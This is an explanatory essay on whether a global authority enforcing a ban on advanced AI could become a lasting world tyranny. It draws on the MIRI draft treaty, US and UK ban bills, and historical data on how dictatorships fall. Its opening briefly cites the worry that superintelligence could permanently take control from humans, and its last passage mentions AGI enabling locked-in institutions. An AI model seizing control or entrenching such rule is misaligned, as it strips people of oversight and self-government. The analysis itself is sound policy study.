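# Would a global authority that bans advanced AI drift toward stable totalitarianism?

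## What would a global AI ban authority do, and what is stable totalitarianism?

A global AI ban authority is an international body, whatever its legal form, with the power to detect and stop prohibited AI development. No such body exists. Proponents think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could kill everyone or permanently take control from humans, and that a single developer anywhere could cause this. If they are right, a ban with gaps would do little to prevent it, and someone would have to monitor most of the world's AI computing. Critics reply that a faction could capture an institution this powerful, or its own officials could widen its mandate, until it became a world tyranny with no foreign power left to overthrow it.

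### Dictatorship, totalitarianism and lock-in

V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classes about half of the world's countries as autocratic. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation focused on large world problems, cites this figure in its overview *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. Most of these autocracies are not totalitarian. An ordinary dictator mainly wants to stay in office, and will often leave churches, businesses and clubs alone as long as they keep out of politics. A totalitarian regime claims control over all of social life and tolerates no independent organisation. 80,000 Hours characterises such regimes by the complete, enforced subservience of the whole population to the state, which rulers maintain through mass violence, surveillance, intrusive policing and an official ideology.

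This definition doesn't require a long reign. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of its people. Stable totalitarianism is totalitarian rule, usually worldwide, that lasts for centuries or longer because nothing inside or outside can end it. Writers differ on how long it must last. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom 80,000 Hours cites, counts only a world totalitarian government that lasts a thousand years or more. The exact number seems less important than why the regime lasts. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 76 years, but its rule isn't stable in this sense, because the country still has stronger neighbours, a border that some people manage to cross, and a succession to settle whenever a leader dies.

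Lock-in is the wider idea of a state of affairs, good or bad, that has become practically irreversible. Human extinction would be a lock-in, and so would a free constitution that nobody could ever repeal. People debating a ban tend to overlook the case where nobody could lift it, even after AI had become safe to build. Such a ban would be a lock-in and a serious loss, but people under it might still vote, worship and form trade unions as they pleased. Showing that a ban might become permanent is therefore not enough to show that it would become totalitarian.

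A world government rules everyone, but it need not control much of their lives or prevent them from voting it out. A world federation with elections and a short list of powers, for example, would not be totalitarian. 80,000 Hours suggests that a totalitarian movement might take over a world government, as such movements have taken over democratic countries. This would be especially dangerous because the regime would face no pressure from other states, and such pressure is one of the main reasons totalitarian regimes have fallen.

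### Forms a ban authority could take

The lightest form of a global ban is a treaty that states enforce themselves. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, described one in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. Each member country would make sure that nobody builds superintelligence on its own soil, and members would deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. In September, he wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that an international ban "does not mean a global regulator" but a coalition of strong countries that ban the technology at home and make sure no one else builds it.

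A treaty of this kind has no central authority that someone could take over, but it still requires a good deal of coercion, all of it by national governments. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill now before the US Congress, gives an idea of how much. It would set up a federal department, and companies would need its permission to develop or distribute advanced models. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order systems disconnected from the internet or disabled, companies could forfeit assets, and some offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. Courts and elections would restrain such a department as much as they restrain the rest of the government.

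The most powerful version would be a world government that makes law binding individuals directly and commands police or soldiers able to overcome any single state. Neither Miotti nor the draft treaty described below proposes this. It matters mainly because a weaker body might turn into something like it, and a critic who fears world tyranny has to explain how that would happen.

An inspectorate run by a few great powers falls between a self-enforced treaty and a world government. It is a central organisation with staff, a budget and rules, but it answers to the governments that founded it and relies on their power.

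### The MIRI draft as an example

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, published a detailed plan for such an inspectorate in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty text with a commentary and stresses that many of its numbers are best guesses.

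The draft has two organs, one of which, the Executive Council, governs. The Council at first consists of the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* adds that it may never grow beyond them. It sets policy, adopts the budget and approves challenge inspections (short-notice visits to sites under suspicion), acting only by consensus. Its members pay for the regular budget. Other countries join its deliberations only when it selects them, so most of the world's states would belong to a regime that they do not govern.

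The Coalition Technical Body, an inspectorate, does the daily work. It has divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use, controlling research and pooling information. Its Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and can be recalled by the Council. The Director-General can create and disband divisions and, where delay poses a security risk, can change the main technical limits at once, but these changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. The Body has no troops, so states carry out any sabotage, seizure or military force, which the draft calls Protective Action.

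The draft's central rule prohibits any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training is the computation that sets an AI model's internal parameters, and FLOP is a count of the arithmetic steps involved. The limit is low enough that existing models already exceed it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by the middle of that year. People could keep using those models, but post-training, the further training of a finished model, would be limited to 10^23 FLOP.

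Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are allowed under supervision. The developer's government reports the run to the Technical Body beforehand and discloses all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. During the run, the Technical Body can ask for copies of the half-trained model and can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities. Training below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission. The Technical Body may also grant exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars, even above the upper limit.

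A limit on training is hard to enforce if inspectors do not know where the chips are, so the draft also regulates hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (16 "H100-equivalents") must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. States would have 120 days to move clusters above this limit into such facilities. After that, they would update a register of the chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working ones until someone certified that they had been destroyed.

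The two rules fit together through simple arithmetic. One H100 performs at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in the number format that the draft uses for counting, so sixteen perform about 1.58 × 10^16. At that speed:

- a run of 10^22 FLOP takes 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week;
- a run of 10^23 FLOP takes about ten weeks;
- a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about two years.

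Real clusters run well below their peak, so the true times would be longer, perhaps double. The largest cluster that may stay unmonitored is therefore far too slow to train a frontier model, as the rule intends. The rule is less effective at enforcing the post-training limit, which a patient violator could exceed within months. Better algorithms would let people do more with the same hardware, so the draft also restricts some research.

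Under the definitions, the parties are to assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation was trying to create superintelligence. Credible evidence of such an attempt entitles states to impose sanctions and, as a last resort, to use force. The presumption makes enforcement workable, since nobody can prove what an unfinished model was for, but it also makes a lot depend on whoever sets the limits.

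Even so, the authority that the draft describes would be nowhere near totalitarian at first. It would control data centres, chip factories and a research field that Scher and colleagues estimate has thousands or tens of thousands of qualified workers. It would have no say over schools, churches, newspapers or elections, so the case against it has to be that it would drift toward totalitarianism over time.

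### The political position in December 2026

Within about a year, the idea of a ban has moved from open letters into bills. In October 2025 a public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he wrote with Representative Greg Casar (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules in place, and commit the United States to seeking international agreements.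 The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That threshold is ten times MIRI's ceiling.

The bill went to committee in September and has not moved since. On 2 December Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, but this had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare one. But the Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). It would then still need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Politico,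 as cited in Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by ControlAI, on 8 September. It would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to push for an international ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the bill, and that the government answered that a ban was not the right approach. Ministers are "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support. Before its second reading, scheduled for 13 November, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day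 On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged this bill unlikely to get much further.

Both bills would create national powers and instruct a government to negotiate, but neither would set up a global authority. They also differ in what they would prohibit, which affects how much power they would give enforcers. The summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which on its face includes AI that is only as good as people. Sobel's bill, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), covers AI that can seriously damage British security because it can subvert or displace the human authorities. The MIRI draft sets the threshold at an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but relies on the FLOP limits because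 nobody can test for that in advance.

### The argument in four links

The claim that a ban authority would drift towards stable totalitarianism is a chain:

1. Governments create coercive powers in order to enforce the ban: inspections, control over hardware, penalties, and force in the last resort.
2. A person, state or faction captures those powers and uses them for its own ends, or the authority expands its mandate beyond AI.
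3. Exit disappears, because no country remains outside the authority's reach where people, capital or dissidents could go. Outside comparison disappears with it: subjects and officials no longer know how people live under other governments.
4. The rulers become irremovable, and the tyranny lasts for centuries.

Caplan makes a version of this argument. He worries that fear of catastrophes such as pandemics, climate change and AI will lead governments to adopt policies, including widespread surveillance, that are especially open to totalitarian takeover. 80,000 Hours lists centralised power drifting towards totalitarianism as one way stable totalitarianism could arise, but does not think that outcome particularly likely. Scher and colleagues reject the argument as a reason to oppose a ban, because they expect far more authoritarian risk from letting the race to superintelligence continue. Miotti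 disputes the argument's premise because he thinks a ban needs no global regulator.

Each link is conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole is a product:

P(tyranny by this route) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

If any one link is unlikely, the combined probability is small. Hardly anyone disputes the first link. Scher and colleagues themselves grant that centralised AI infrastructure, monitored training and the tracking of researchers could all serve authoritarian ends. People disagree about the other links, and a critic can fairly object to treating the links as independent. A ban has to reach every country to work, and the MIRI draft would deny AI chips to states that stay out. Part of what the third link describes would therefore be built into the ban before anyone captured the authority.

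The size of that part depends on what people would need to escape from. Under the draft as written, no country would be a refuge for someone who wanted to train a very large model, but someone who wanted to publish a newspaper or found a political party would have about as many refuges as today, because some two hundred governments would still run their own affairs under their own laws. To complete the third link, the authority, or whoever had captured it, would have to turn control of one industry into control of those governments. In conquest, the more familiar route to world domination, a totalitarian regime comes first and then has to subdue everyone else. Here the worldwide institution would come first, with its members' consent, and totalitarians would have to come later and make use of it.

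## Why would a world tyranny be harder to end than a national one?

A national tyranny has neighbours that may invade it, take in people who flee it, outgrow it, or live visibly better than its subjects do. A world tyranny would have none, and the last two steps of the argument depend on how much difference that would make.

### The argument from Kant to Caplan

Kant (1795), in *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, preferred separate states, even with their wars, to a merger of all states under one superior power. He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then fall into anarchy. Later writers often credit him with a different worry. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, Kant feared a tyrannical world state because no outside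 power could defeat it or support rebels against it, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. A worry about stable totalitarianism has to rest on this later version, because the despotism Kant described would collapse by itself.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with a firm, a club or a country can leave it, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Under a world tyranny, people would have no other country to move to, and the government would punish them for complaining. Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the people who leave first are often the ones who would have complained loudest.

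In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin (2017) argues that a world government would stop people from choosing a different government by moving abroad. He favours free trade and a strong presumption for open borders, and he opposes world government for the same reasons. A single voter has almost no chance of changing the result of an election, but someone who moves abroad does choose a different government, and so has more reason to find out what it is like. Somin admits that a world state might remove its internal borders and so give people more places to move to, but he points out that many governments restrict internal movement too.

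Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, started from the observation that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. In extracts that he posted at Econlib (2005) he asked whether this was inherent in such regimes or a lucky accident. Hitler's regime fell to foreign armies in its thirteenth year. The Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors relaxed the system. Caplan thinks that the outside world had a hand in this as well. A regime that wants to keep up with freer rivals has to let its future leaders learn from them, and what they learn demoralises them. He calls this the totalitarian dilemma, and a regime without rivals would escape it. (Succession would still cause trouble of its own.)

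These writers describe four outside pressures on a tyranny: foreign conquest, emigration, economic and military rivalry, and the example of freer countries. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### How dictators have lost power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by what he calls non-constitutional means. The count excludes leaders who died naturally in office or left under the regime's own rules.

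| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders removed more than two thirds of the leaders, and foreign powers removed only about one in twenty. A world tyrant would still need generals, ministers and bodyguards, so it seems the absence of foreign armies would make removal only a little harder.

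The first problem with taking comfort from this is that a regime often survives its leader. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, counted regimes instead of leaders, defining a regime mainly by the group from which its leaders come. By this definition, Iran has had two autocratic regimes since 1925, and China has had one since 1949. Their data cover 280 regimes in 110 countries between 1946 and 2010. About 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of those endings led to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes brought democracy. How a regime falls also seems to matter. Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to coups, uprisings, insurgents or invaders gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders. Coups are a common way to remove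 a dictator, but if this pattern holds, they usually leave the country an autocracy. Geddes and colleagues warn, however, that such raw shares do not establish causes.

Most of the leaders in Svolik's count were also ordinary dictators. Foreign armies played a much larger part in ending the few totalitarian regimes. They destroyed Nazi Germany, and in 1979 the Vietnamese army drove the Khmer Rouge from power. In Italy, the king dismissed Mussolini about two weeks after Allied troops landed in Sicily. These cases are too few to support a percentage, especially since two come from the same war, but they suggest that 5% is too low for the kind of regime that critics of a ban have in mind.

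Even so, a regime would need a very low yearly risk of falling to last for centuries. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, the most durable autocracies were monarchies, which fell at a rate of about 2% a year. If that risk stayed constant, a monarchy would have a 13% chance of surviving for a century (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13) and practically no chance of surviving for a thousand years. An even chance of lasting 300 years would require a yearly risk of about 0.23%, and an even chance of lasting a thousand years would require about 0.07%, almost thirty times lower than the monarchies' rate. If foreign intervention accounts for one twentieth of a regime's risk, as it does for the leaders in Svolik's data, removing it would only lower 2% to 1.9%. Real risks are not constant, and a regime that has survived its first decades is probably safer than a new one, but the gap is too large for the loss of foreign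 threats to close. For a world tyranny to last that long, either the outside world must also add a great deal to regimes' risk indirectly, or the tyranny would need some other way to protect itself from its own insiders.

### Outside influence behind domestic events

Counts like Svolik's classify each leader's fall by its immediate cause, so they miss foreign influence on the people who caused it. The superpowers armed and financed many dictatorships during the Cold War, and Geddes and colleagues link the rise and decline of military and dominant-party regimes to that support. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report that military regimes made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and became far rarer afterwards. They think the changed aims of Western powers almost certainly helped reduce the share of leaders who fell to coups.

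Meanwhile revolts came to account for a larger share of autocrats' exits. *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, a Good Authority analysis that extends Svolik's data to 2012, puts that share at 4% during the Cold War and 12% after it. From 2010 to 2012, the years of the Arab Spring, it was one in four. The shares in the table therefore reflect a particular international order, and they could be quite different in a world without foreign powers.

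It is not obvious that the absence of foreign powers would make a world tyranny harder to end. Critics of world government mostly have in mind foreigners who bring tyrannies down, but foreigners also rescue them. Chinese troops saved North Korea from defeat in 1950, and Soviet tanks put down an uprising in East Germany in 1953. A world tyranny could expect no such help. It would have to put down every rebellion with its own forces, which might change sides, and in that respect it would be more exposed than a client state.

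### What emigration and television did in East Germany

East Germany is a good test of whether emigration and the example of a freer country help end a tyranny. West Germany was richer and freer, spoke the same language, broadcast into East German homes, and gave citizenship to any East German who got across. The regime collapsed in the autumn of 1989. The Politburo removed its leader, Erich Honecker, after weeks of mass emigration and protest, knowing that Moscow would not send tanks again. A count of immediate causes would attribute his fall to insiders and leave out these conditions.

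In a 1993 essay on the fate of the German Democratic Republic, Hirschman argued that emigration had weakened protest for most of the state's history, consistent with his earlier theory. Around 2.7 million people left between 1949 and August 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. Even afterwards, the government could get rid of troublesome citizens by allowing or forcing them to go west. Polish dissidents had no other Polish state to move to, and Poland had a much stronger opposition.

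In 1989 emigration had the opposite effect. On 11 September Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, and tens of thousands left within weeks. The departures were now public, so they showed everyone how many others were discontented, and they alarmed people who wanted to stay. Some of the first demonstrators in Leipzig chanted that they wanted to leave. Others answered that they were staying, which worried the government more. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched there and the police let them pass. The Wall opened a month later. In a 2003 article comparing East German counties, the sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim found both of Hirschman's effects. Emigration encouraged protest up to a point, but beyond that it removed too many potential protesters.

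Sudden emigration that a government cannot stop may help bring it down, while steady emigration that it controls may help it survive. East Germany sold more than 30,000 political prisoners to West Germany between the early 1960s and 1989, which earned it hard currency and removed opponents. In 1980 Fidel Castro allowed about 125,000 Cubans to sail to Florida from the port of Mariel, and his regime outlived him. A world tyranny might therefore face more domestic opposition, because its most determined enemies could not leave. This does not refute Somin's main point, because the Cubans who reached Florida escaped Castro whether or not their leaving helped him, and nobody could escape a world tyranny by emigrating.

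The effect of example is harder to measure, since people who seek out foreign media usually differ from those who don't. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller addressed this problem with a natural experiment, in which chance has already sorted people into comparable groups. Most East Germans could receive West German television, but hills and distance kept the signal from reaching the area around Dresden and a corner of the north-east. Using surveys that an East German research institute carried out in the late 1980s, they compared respondents from areas with and without reception. They found that watching West German television made people more satisfied with life in East Germany and with the regime. Official records also show more applications to emigrate from areas without reception. Kern and Hainmueller argue that East Germans watched mainly for entertainment,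 which made life under the regime more bearable.

This counts against the claim that seeing freer countries undermines tyrannies. Somin, for instance, credits the example of the West with an important role in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. But people around Dresden could still listen to Western radio, read letters from relatives and talk to visitors, so they knew that West Germany was richer and freer. Kern and Hainmueller measured only what television added to that knowledge in ordinary times. Television may matter more in a crisis. On the night of 9 November 1989, West German news reported that the border was open before the guards had orders to open it, and the reports helped draw the crowds that led the guards to open it. However, Kern's later study of the 1989 protests found no sign that they spread faster or further where people could watch West German television.

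### Does rivalry weaken tyrannies or feed them?

The totalitarian dilemma fits the late Soviet Union fairly well. Its leaders could see that it was falling behind the West in technology and wealth, and Mikhail Gorbachev's attempt to catch up loosened the controls that had kept the Communist Party in power. Without foreign rivals, he would have had less reason to try. Somin makes a similar argument about ordinary government. A world state would have no other states' successes to copy, and it would not face the competition for investment and skilled workers that limits how badly states can treat investors and workers.

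But rivalry also gives rulers a reason to repress. In 1931 Stalin defended his brutal pace of industrialisation by saying that the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and would be crushed if it did not catch up in ten. Caplan accepts a version of this. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, which discusses Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, he writes that totalitarian regimes keep power by filling their subjects with fear of "vicious external enemies". *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* reports the political scientist Daniel Deudney's argument that a world government, facing no foreign threats, would lack the excuse rulers usually give for conscription, heavy taxes, martial law and the suppression of dissent, and so could stay small and federal.

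Deudney's argument is weaker for an AI ban authority than for world governments in general. Such an authority would exist because someone might be secretly building superintelligence, a threat that never fully goes away. The threat may be real, which would make it a more persuasive excuse than an invented one. Officials could cite it against critics, and outsiders would find it hard to check.

Tokugawa Japan is probably the best historical example of how a regime fares when long isolation shields it from foreign rivals. In the 1630s the shoguns, Japan's military rulers, forbade their subjects to go abroad, on pain of death, and soon confined European trade to a few Dutch merchants at Nagasaki. Their regime lasted from 1603 to 1868. It survived famines and many peasant revolts, but fell just fifteen years after an American squadron under Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 and demanded that Japan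 open its ports. We would expect this if outside pressure is what brings down old autocracies.

Tokugawa Japan is an imperfect example because its government was never totalitarian. Some 260 lords governed their own domains, many with their own troops and finances. The shogunate also had serious money troubles long before Perry came. Foreign pressure set off the crisis, but an alliance of two domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, led the overthrow. A fully totalitarian regime would have disarmed such domains. North Korea is closer to totalitarianism but a worse test of isolation, because it has relied on foreign patrons throughout its existence.

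The evidence supports a weaker form of Caplan's and Somin's argument. Other countries have helped to end totalitarian regimes by putting pressure on them, and have given refuge to many of their victims, so losing that help would matter. But most dictators have fallen to people close to them, and emigration and foreign television have sometimes made regimes more stable. Somin himself thinks a world government would probably not become totalitarian within a century or two.

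### Which pressures would a ban on AI remove?

A ban on advanced AI would not by itself abolish states, borders, armies or migration. It would make one technology unavailable everywhere. How much outside pressure survives depends on which kind of authority enforces the ban:

| Pressure | Treaty that states enforce themselves | Inspectorate run by great powers | World government |
|---|---|---|---|
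| Conquest | Survives | Survives, though no one could defeat the governing powers if they acted together | Ends, leaving only rebellion and civil war |
| Emigration | Survives, except as a way to escape the ban | Survives, except as a way to escape the ban | Shrinks to movement between provinces, if the rulers allow it |
| Rivalry | Survives outside advanced AI | Survives outside advanced AI, as long as the governing powers remain rivals | Ends |
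| Example | Survives, except for examples of life with more advanced AI | Survives, except for examples of life with more advanced AI | Shrinks to differences between provinces and memories of the past |

Under a self-enforced treaty, a Belarusian dissident could still flee to Lithuania, and Belarusians could still see that Lithuanians live better. But the treaty would remove some of the rivalry between countries. Today a government that drives out its scientists risks falling behind in AI, and under a ban it would lose less by doing so. This would weaken the totalitarian dilemma in one important industry, though closed societies would still be at a disadvantage in energy, medicine, ordinary software and most weapons.

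A worldwide ban would leave no outside country to serve as an example, which could help lock in the ban itself, though this has less bearing on tyranny. If no country may develop advanced AI, none can show that it has done so safely, and people living under the ban will find it hard to judge whether they still need it.

The middle column of the table depends heavily on relations between the governing powers, which under the MIRI draft would be the United States and China. As long as they distrust each other, each has an interest in exposing the other's abuses, and people at odds with one can look to the other for help. If they became partners in repression, third countries would keep their armies and borders but would struggle to resist. Somin described a milder form of this danger in an early version of his argument on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He wrote that a world government could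 organise national governments into a cartel, so that they all still existed but stopped competing with one another.

In a later version for the Cato Institute, he gave the example of the global minimum tax on multinational firms proposed by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About 140 governments endorsed it, but he expected many of them never to pass the necessary laws, because nobody could make them. Governments tend to break agreements to stop competing unless someone can punish them for it. An AI ban is an agreement to stop competing in one field, and the MIRI draft would give the great powers the means to punish violators. They could try to use the same means to enforce agreements on taxes, migration or political exiles. Each of these would remove some of the outside pressure that the ban had left in place.

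Somin extends his warning to strong global governance that stops short of a world state. He argues that the more powerful and centralised it becomes, the more likely it is to turn into a world state in all but name, and that voters may not notice in time because nobody has called it one. Yet his remedy for global problems is cooperation between a few major powers, and he cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer as a success. A self-enforced treaty of the kind Miotti proposes fits that remedy fairly well. The MIRI draft also begins with an agreement between a few major powers, but it allows them to use force against countries that never joined. Somin's argument supports that kind of cooperation but counts against enforcing it this way.

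## Could rulers without advanced AI avoid the failures that end dictatorships?

Even with no foreign enemies, the rulers of a world tyranny would grow old and die, and they would depend on officials who were afraid to tell them the truth. Past dictatorships have coped badly with both problems. Some writers think that advanced AI could solve them permanently. If they are right, a worldwide ban would make stable totalitarianism harder to achieve, even though it might also lead to it. How much harder depends on what rulers could do with the AI that the ban still allows.

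### The problem of succession

A dictator's supporters are loyal partly because they expect him to reward them. If he grows old without an heir, nobody can promise that the rewards will continue after his death. His supporters expect a struggle that the losers may not survive, so they start gathering allies, and one of them may strike first. If he names an heir, they know whom to back, but the heir now gains from the dictator's death and has the status to attract followers. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem. An heir much younger than the ruler can wait for him to die, which is why the economist Gordon Tullock thought autocrats would be safest under primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits.

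In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic rivals murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. Dividing the share deposed by the average reign gives a rough yearly risk of being deposed.

| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Yearly risk |
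|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son inherits | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 0.7% |
| Election, usually by nobles | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 4% |
| Brothers inherit before sons | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 6% |

Kings who were already secure may have found it easier to introduce primogeniture, so Kokkonen and Sundell also compared reigns within the same state under different rules. The risk under primogeniture was still about two thirds lower than under election, though this test rests on only the twelve states that changed their rule. A later book, summarised in Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, found that primogeniture was also associated with longer dynasties and fewer civil wars at successions. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that large families also protected monarchs against challengers from outside the family.

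Primogeniture brought this stability but weakened kings against foreign enemies, because it sometimes put children and incompetents on the throne. Kokkonen and Sundell found that at first it made monarchs more likely to lose their thrones to foreign enemies, and that this took two or three centuries to reverse. With no rival states, a world tyrant would have much less to fear from leaving power to an incompetent heir. In the same data, each additional foreign deposition a state suffered in a century was associated with about a 39% higher risk to its monarchs from their own elites. Weak states may have suffered from both, but if foreign threats encouraged domestic plots, a world tyranny would be safer from its own insiders than the count of dictators' falls suggests. A king's death could also set off an international war, according to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022),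 whereas a world tyranny would face only civil wars.

An orderly succession can still bring in someone with different aims. Stalin died in 1953 without an agreed heir, and by the end of the year his colleagues had executed Lavrenty Beria, who ran the security police. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle, denounced Stalin in 1956 and was voted out by the party in 1964. The party then managed three peaceful handovers between 1982 and 1985. In the last, its leaders chose Mikhail Gorbachev, and within seven years the party had lost power and the Soviet Union had dissolved.

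Mao had even more trouble with his heirs. Liu Shaoqi died in custody after Mao turned on him. Lin Biao, named as successor in the 1969 party constitution, died in a plane crash two years later while fleeing the country. Hua Guofeng, the heir when Mao died in 1976, arrested Mao's widow and her allies within a month, but Deng Xiaoping soon pushed him aside and opened the economy to markets. The party managed orderly handovers in 2002 and 2012, but in 2018 Xi Jinping had the limit on presidential terms abolished, and he began a third term as party leader in 2022 with no obvious heir. The party has outlasted all this, so a good organisation can survive bad successions, though it has been much less successful at preserving what Mao wanted.

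### What frightened people keep from their rulers

In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described what he called the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the more reason they have to feign loyalty, and the less he knows about who would stand by him in a crisis. On 21 December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a mass rally in Bucharest to show that the people supported him. The crowd jeered, and he fled the next day.

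Fear also distorts what rulers hear about the economy. In 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials claimed a grain harvest of about 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was closer to 200 million. The state based its grain collections on the false figures, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that even with honest officials, planners could not gather all the knowledge an economy needs in time, because much of it is local and soon out of date. Prices pass on the part that matters to others. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without needing to know why. Planners in the Soviet bloc used world market prices to set the prices of trade between their own countries, but a planned world economy would have no outside prices to copy.

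These economic failures have hurt subjects far more than rulers. The Chinese Communist Party stayed in power through its famine, as the Kim family did through North Korea's in the 1990s. Economic weakness endangered the Soviet regime mainly because it had to keep up with rivals, and a world tyranny would have none. Its rulers could also allow markets, as China does, although they would then have to tolerate people with independent wealth. Not knowing who is disloyal seems the greater danger, since many dictators are overthrown by people close to them.

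### How small the yearly risk has to be

If a regime has the same chance h of collapsing in every year, the probability that it lasts T years is

P(survives T years) = (1 − h)^T

At an h of 5% a year, half of all regimes would be gone after about 14 years. The rate for modern monarchies was about 2%, still far above the 0.07% that would give a regime an even chance of lasting a thousand years. The 0.7% rate for European kings under primogeniture is not comparable, because it measures a king's risk of being deposed, and the kingdom usually continued under someone else. Even at that rate, the chance of a thousand years without a deposition would be less than one in a thousand.

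Succession alone is a serious threat to a regime's survival. Suppose that a regime changes leaders every twenty years and that nothing else threatens it. In a thousand years it would go through fifty successions, and it would need a 98.6% chance of surviving each one to have an even chance of surviving them all. The Soviet Communist Party went through about six successions after Lenin. One led to the end of its rule and another to the end of Stalin's mass terror.

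These estimates assume that we know h, but nobody knows it for a kind of regime that has never existed. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a world tyranny would face a yearly risk of 2%, and a 5% chance that it would face one of only 0.05%. At the average risk of 1.9%, it would have almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. But its chance across both cases is about 3% (0.05 × 0.9995^1000 ≈ 0.03), nearly all of it from the unlikely low-risk case. We therefore can't rule out a very durable tyranny from history, but given that history, critics have to explain how a regime could get its risk so low. Advanced AI is the best explanation anyone has offered.

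### What advanced AI would add

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any fixed goals for millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, so their argument does not depend on superintelligence. They say little about how likely such institutions are.

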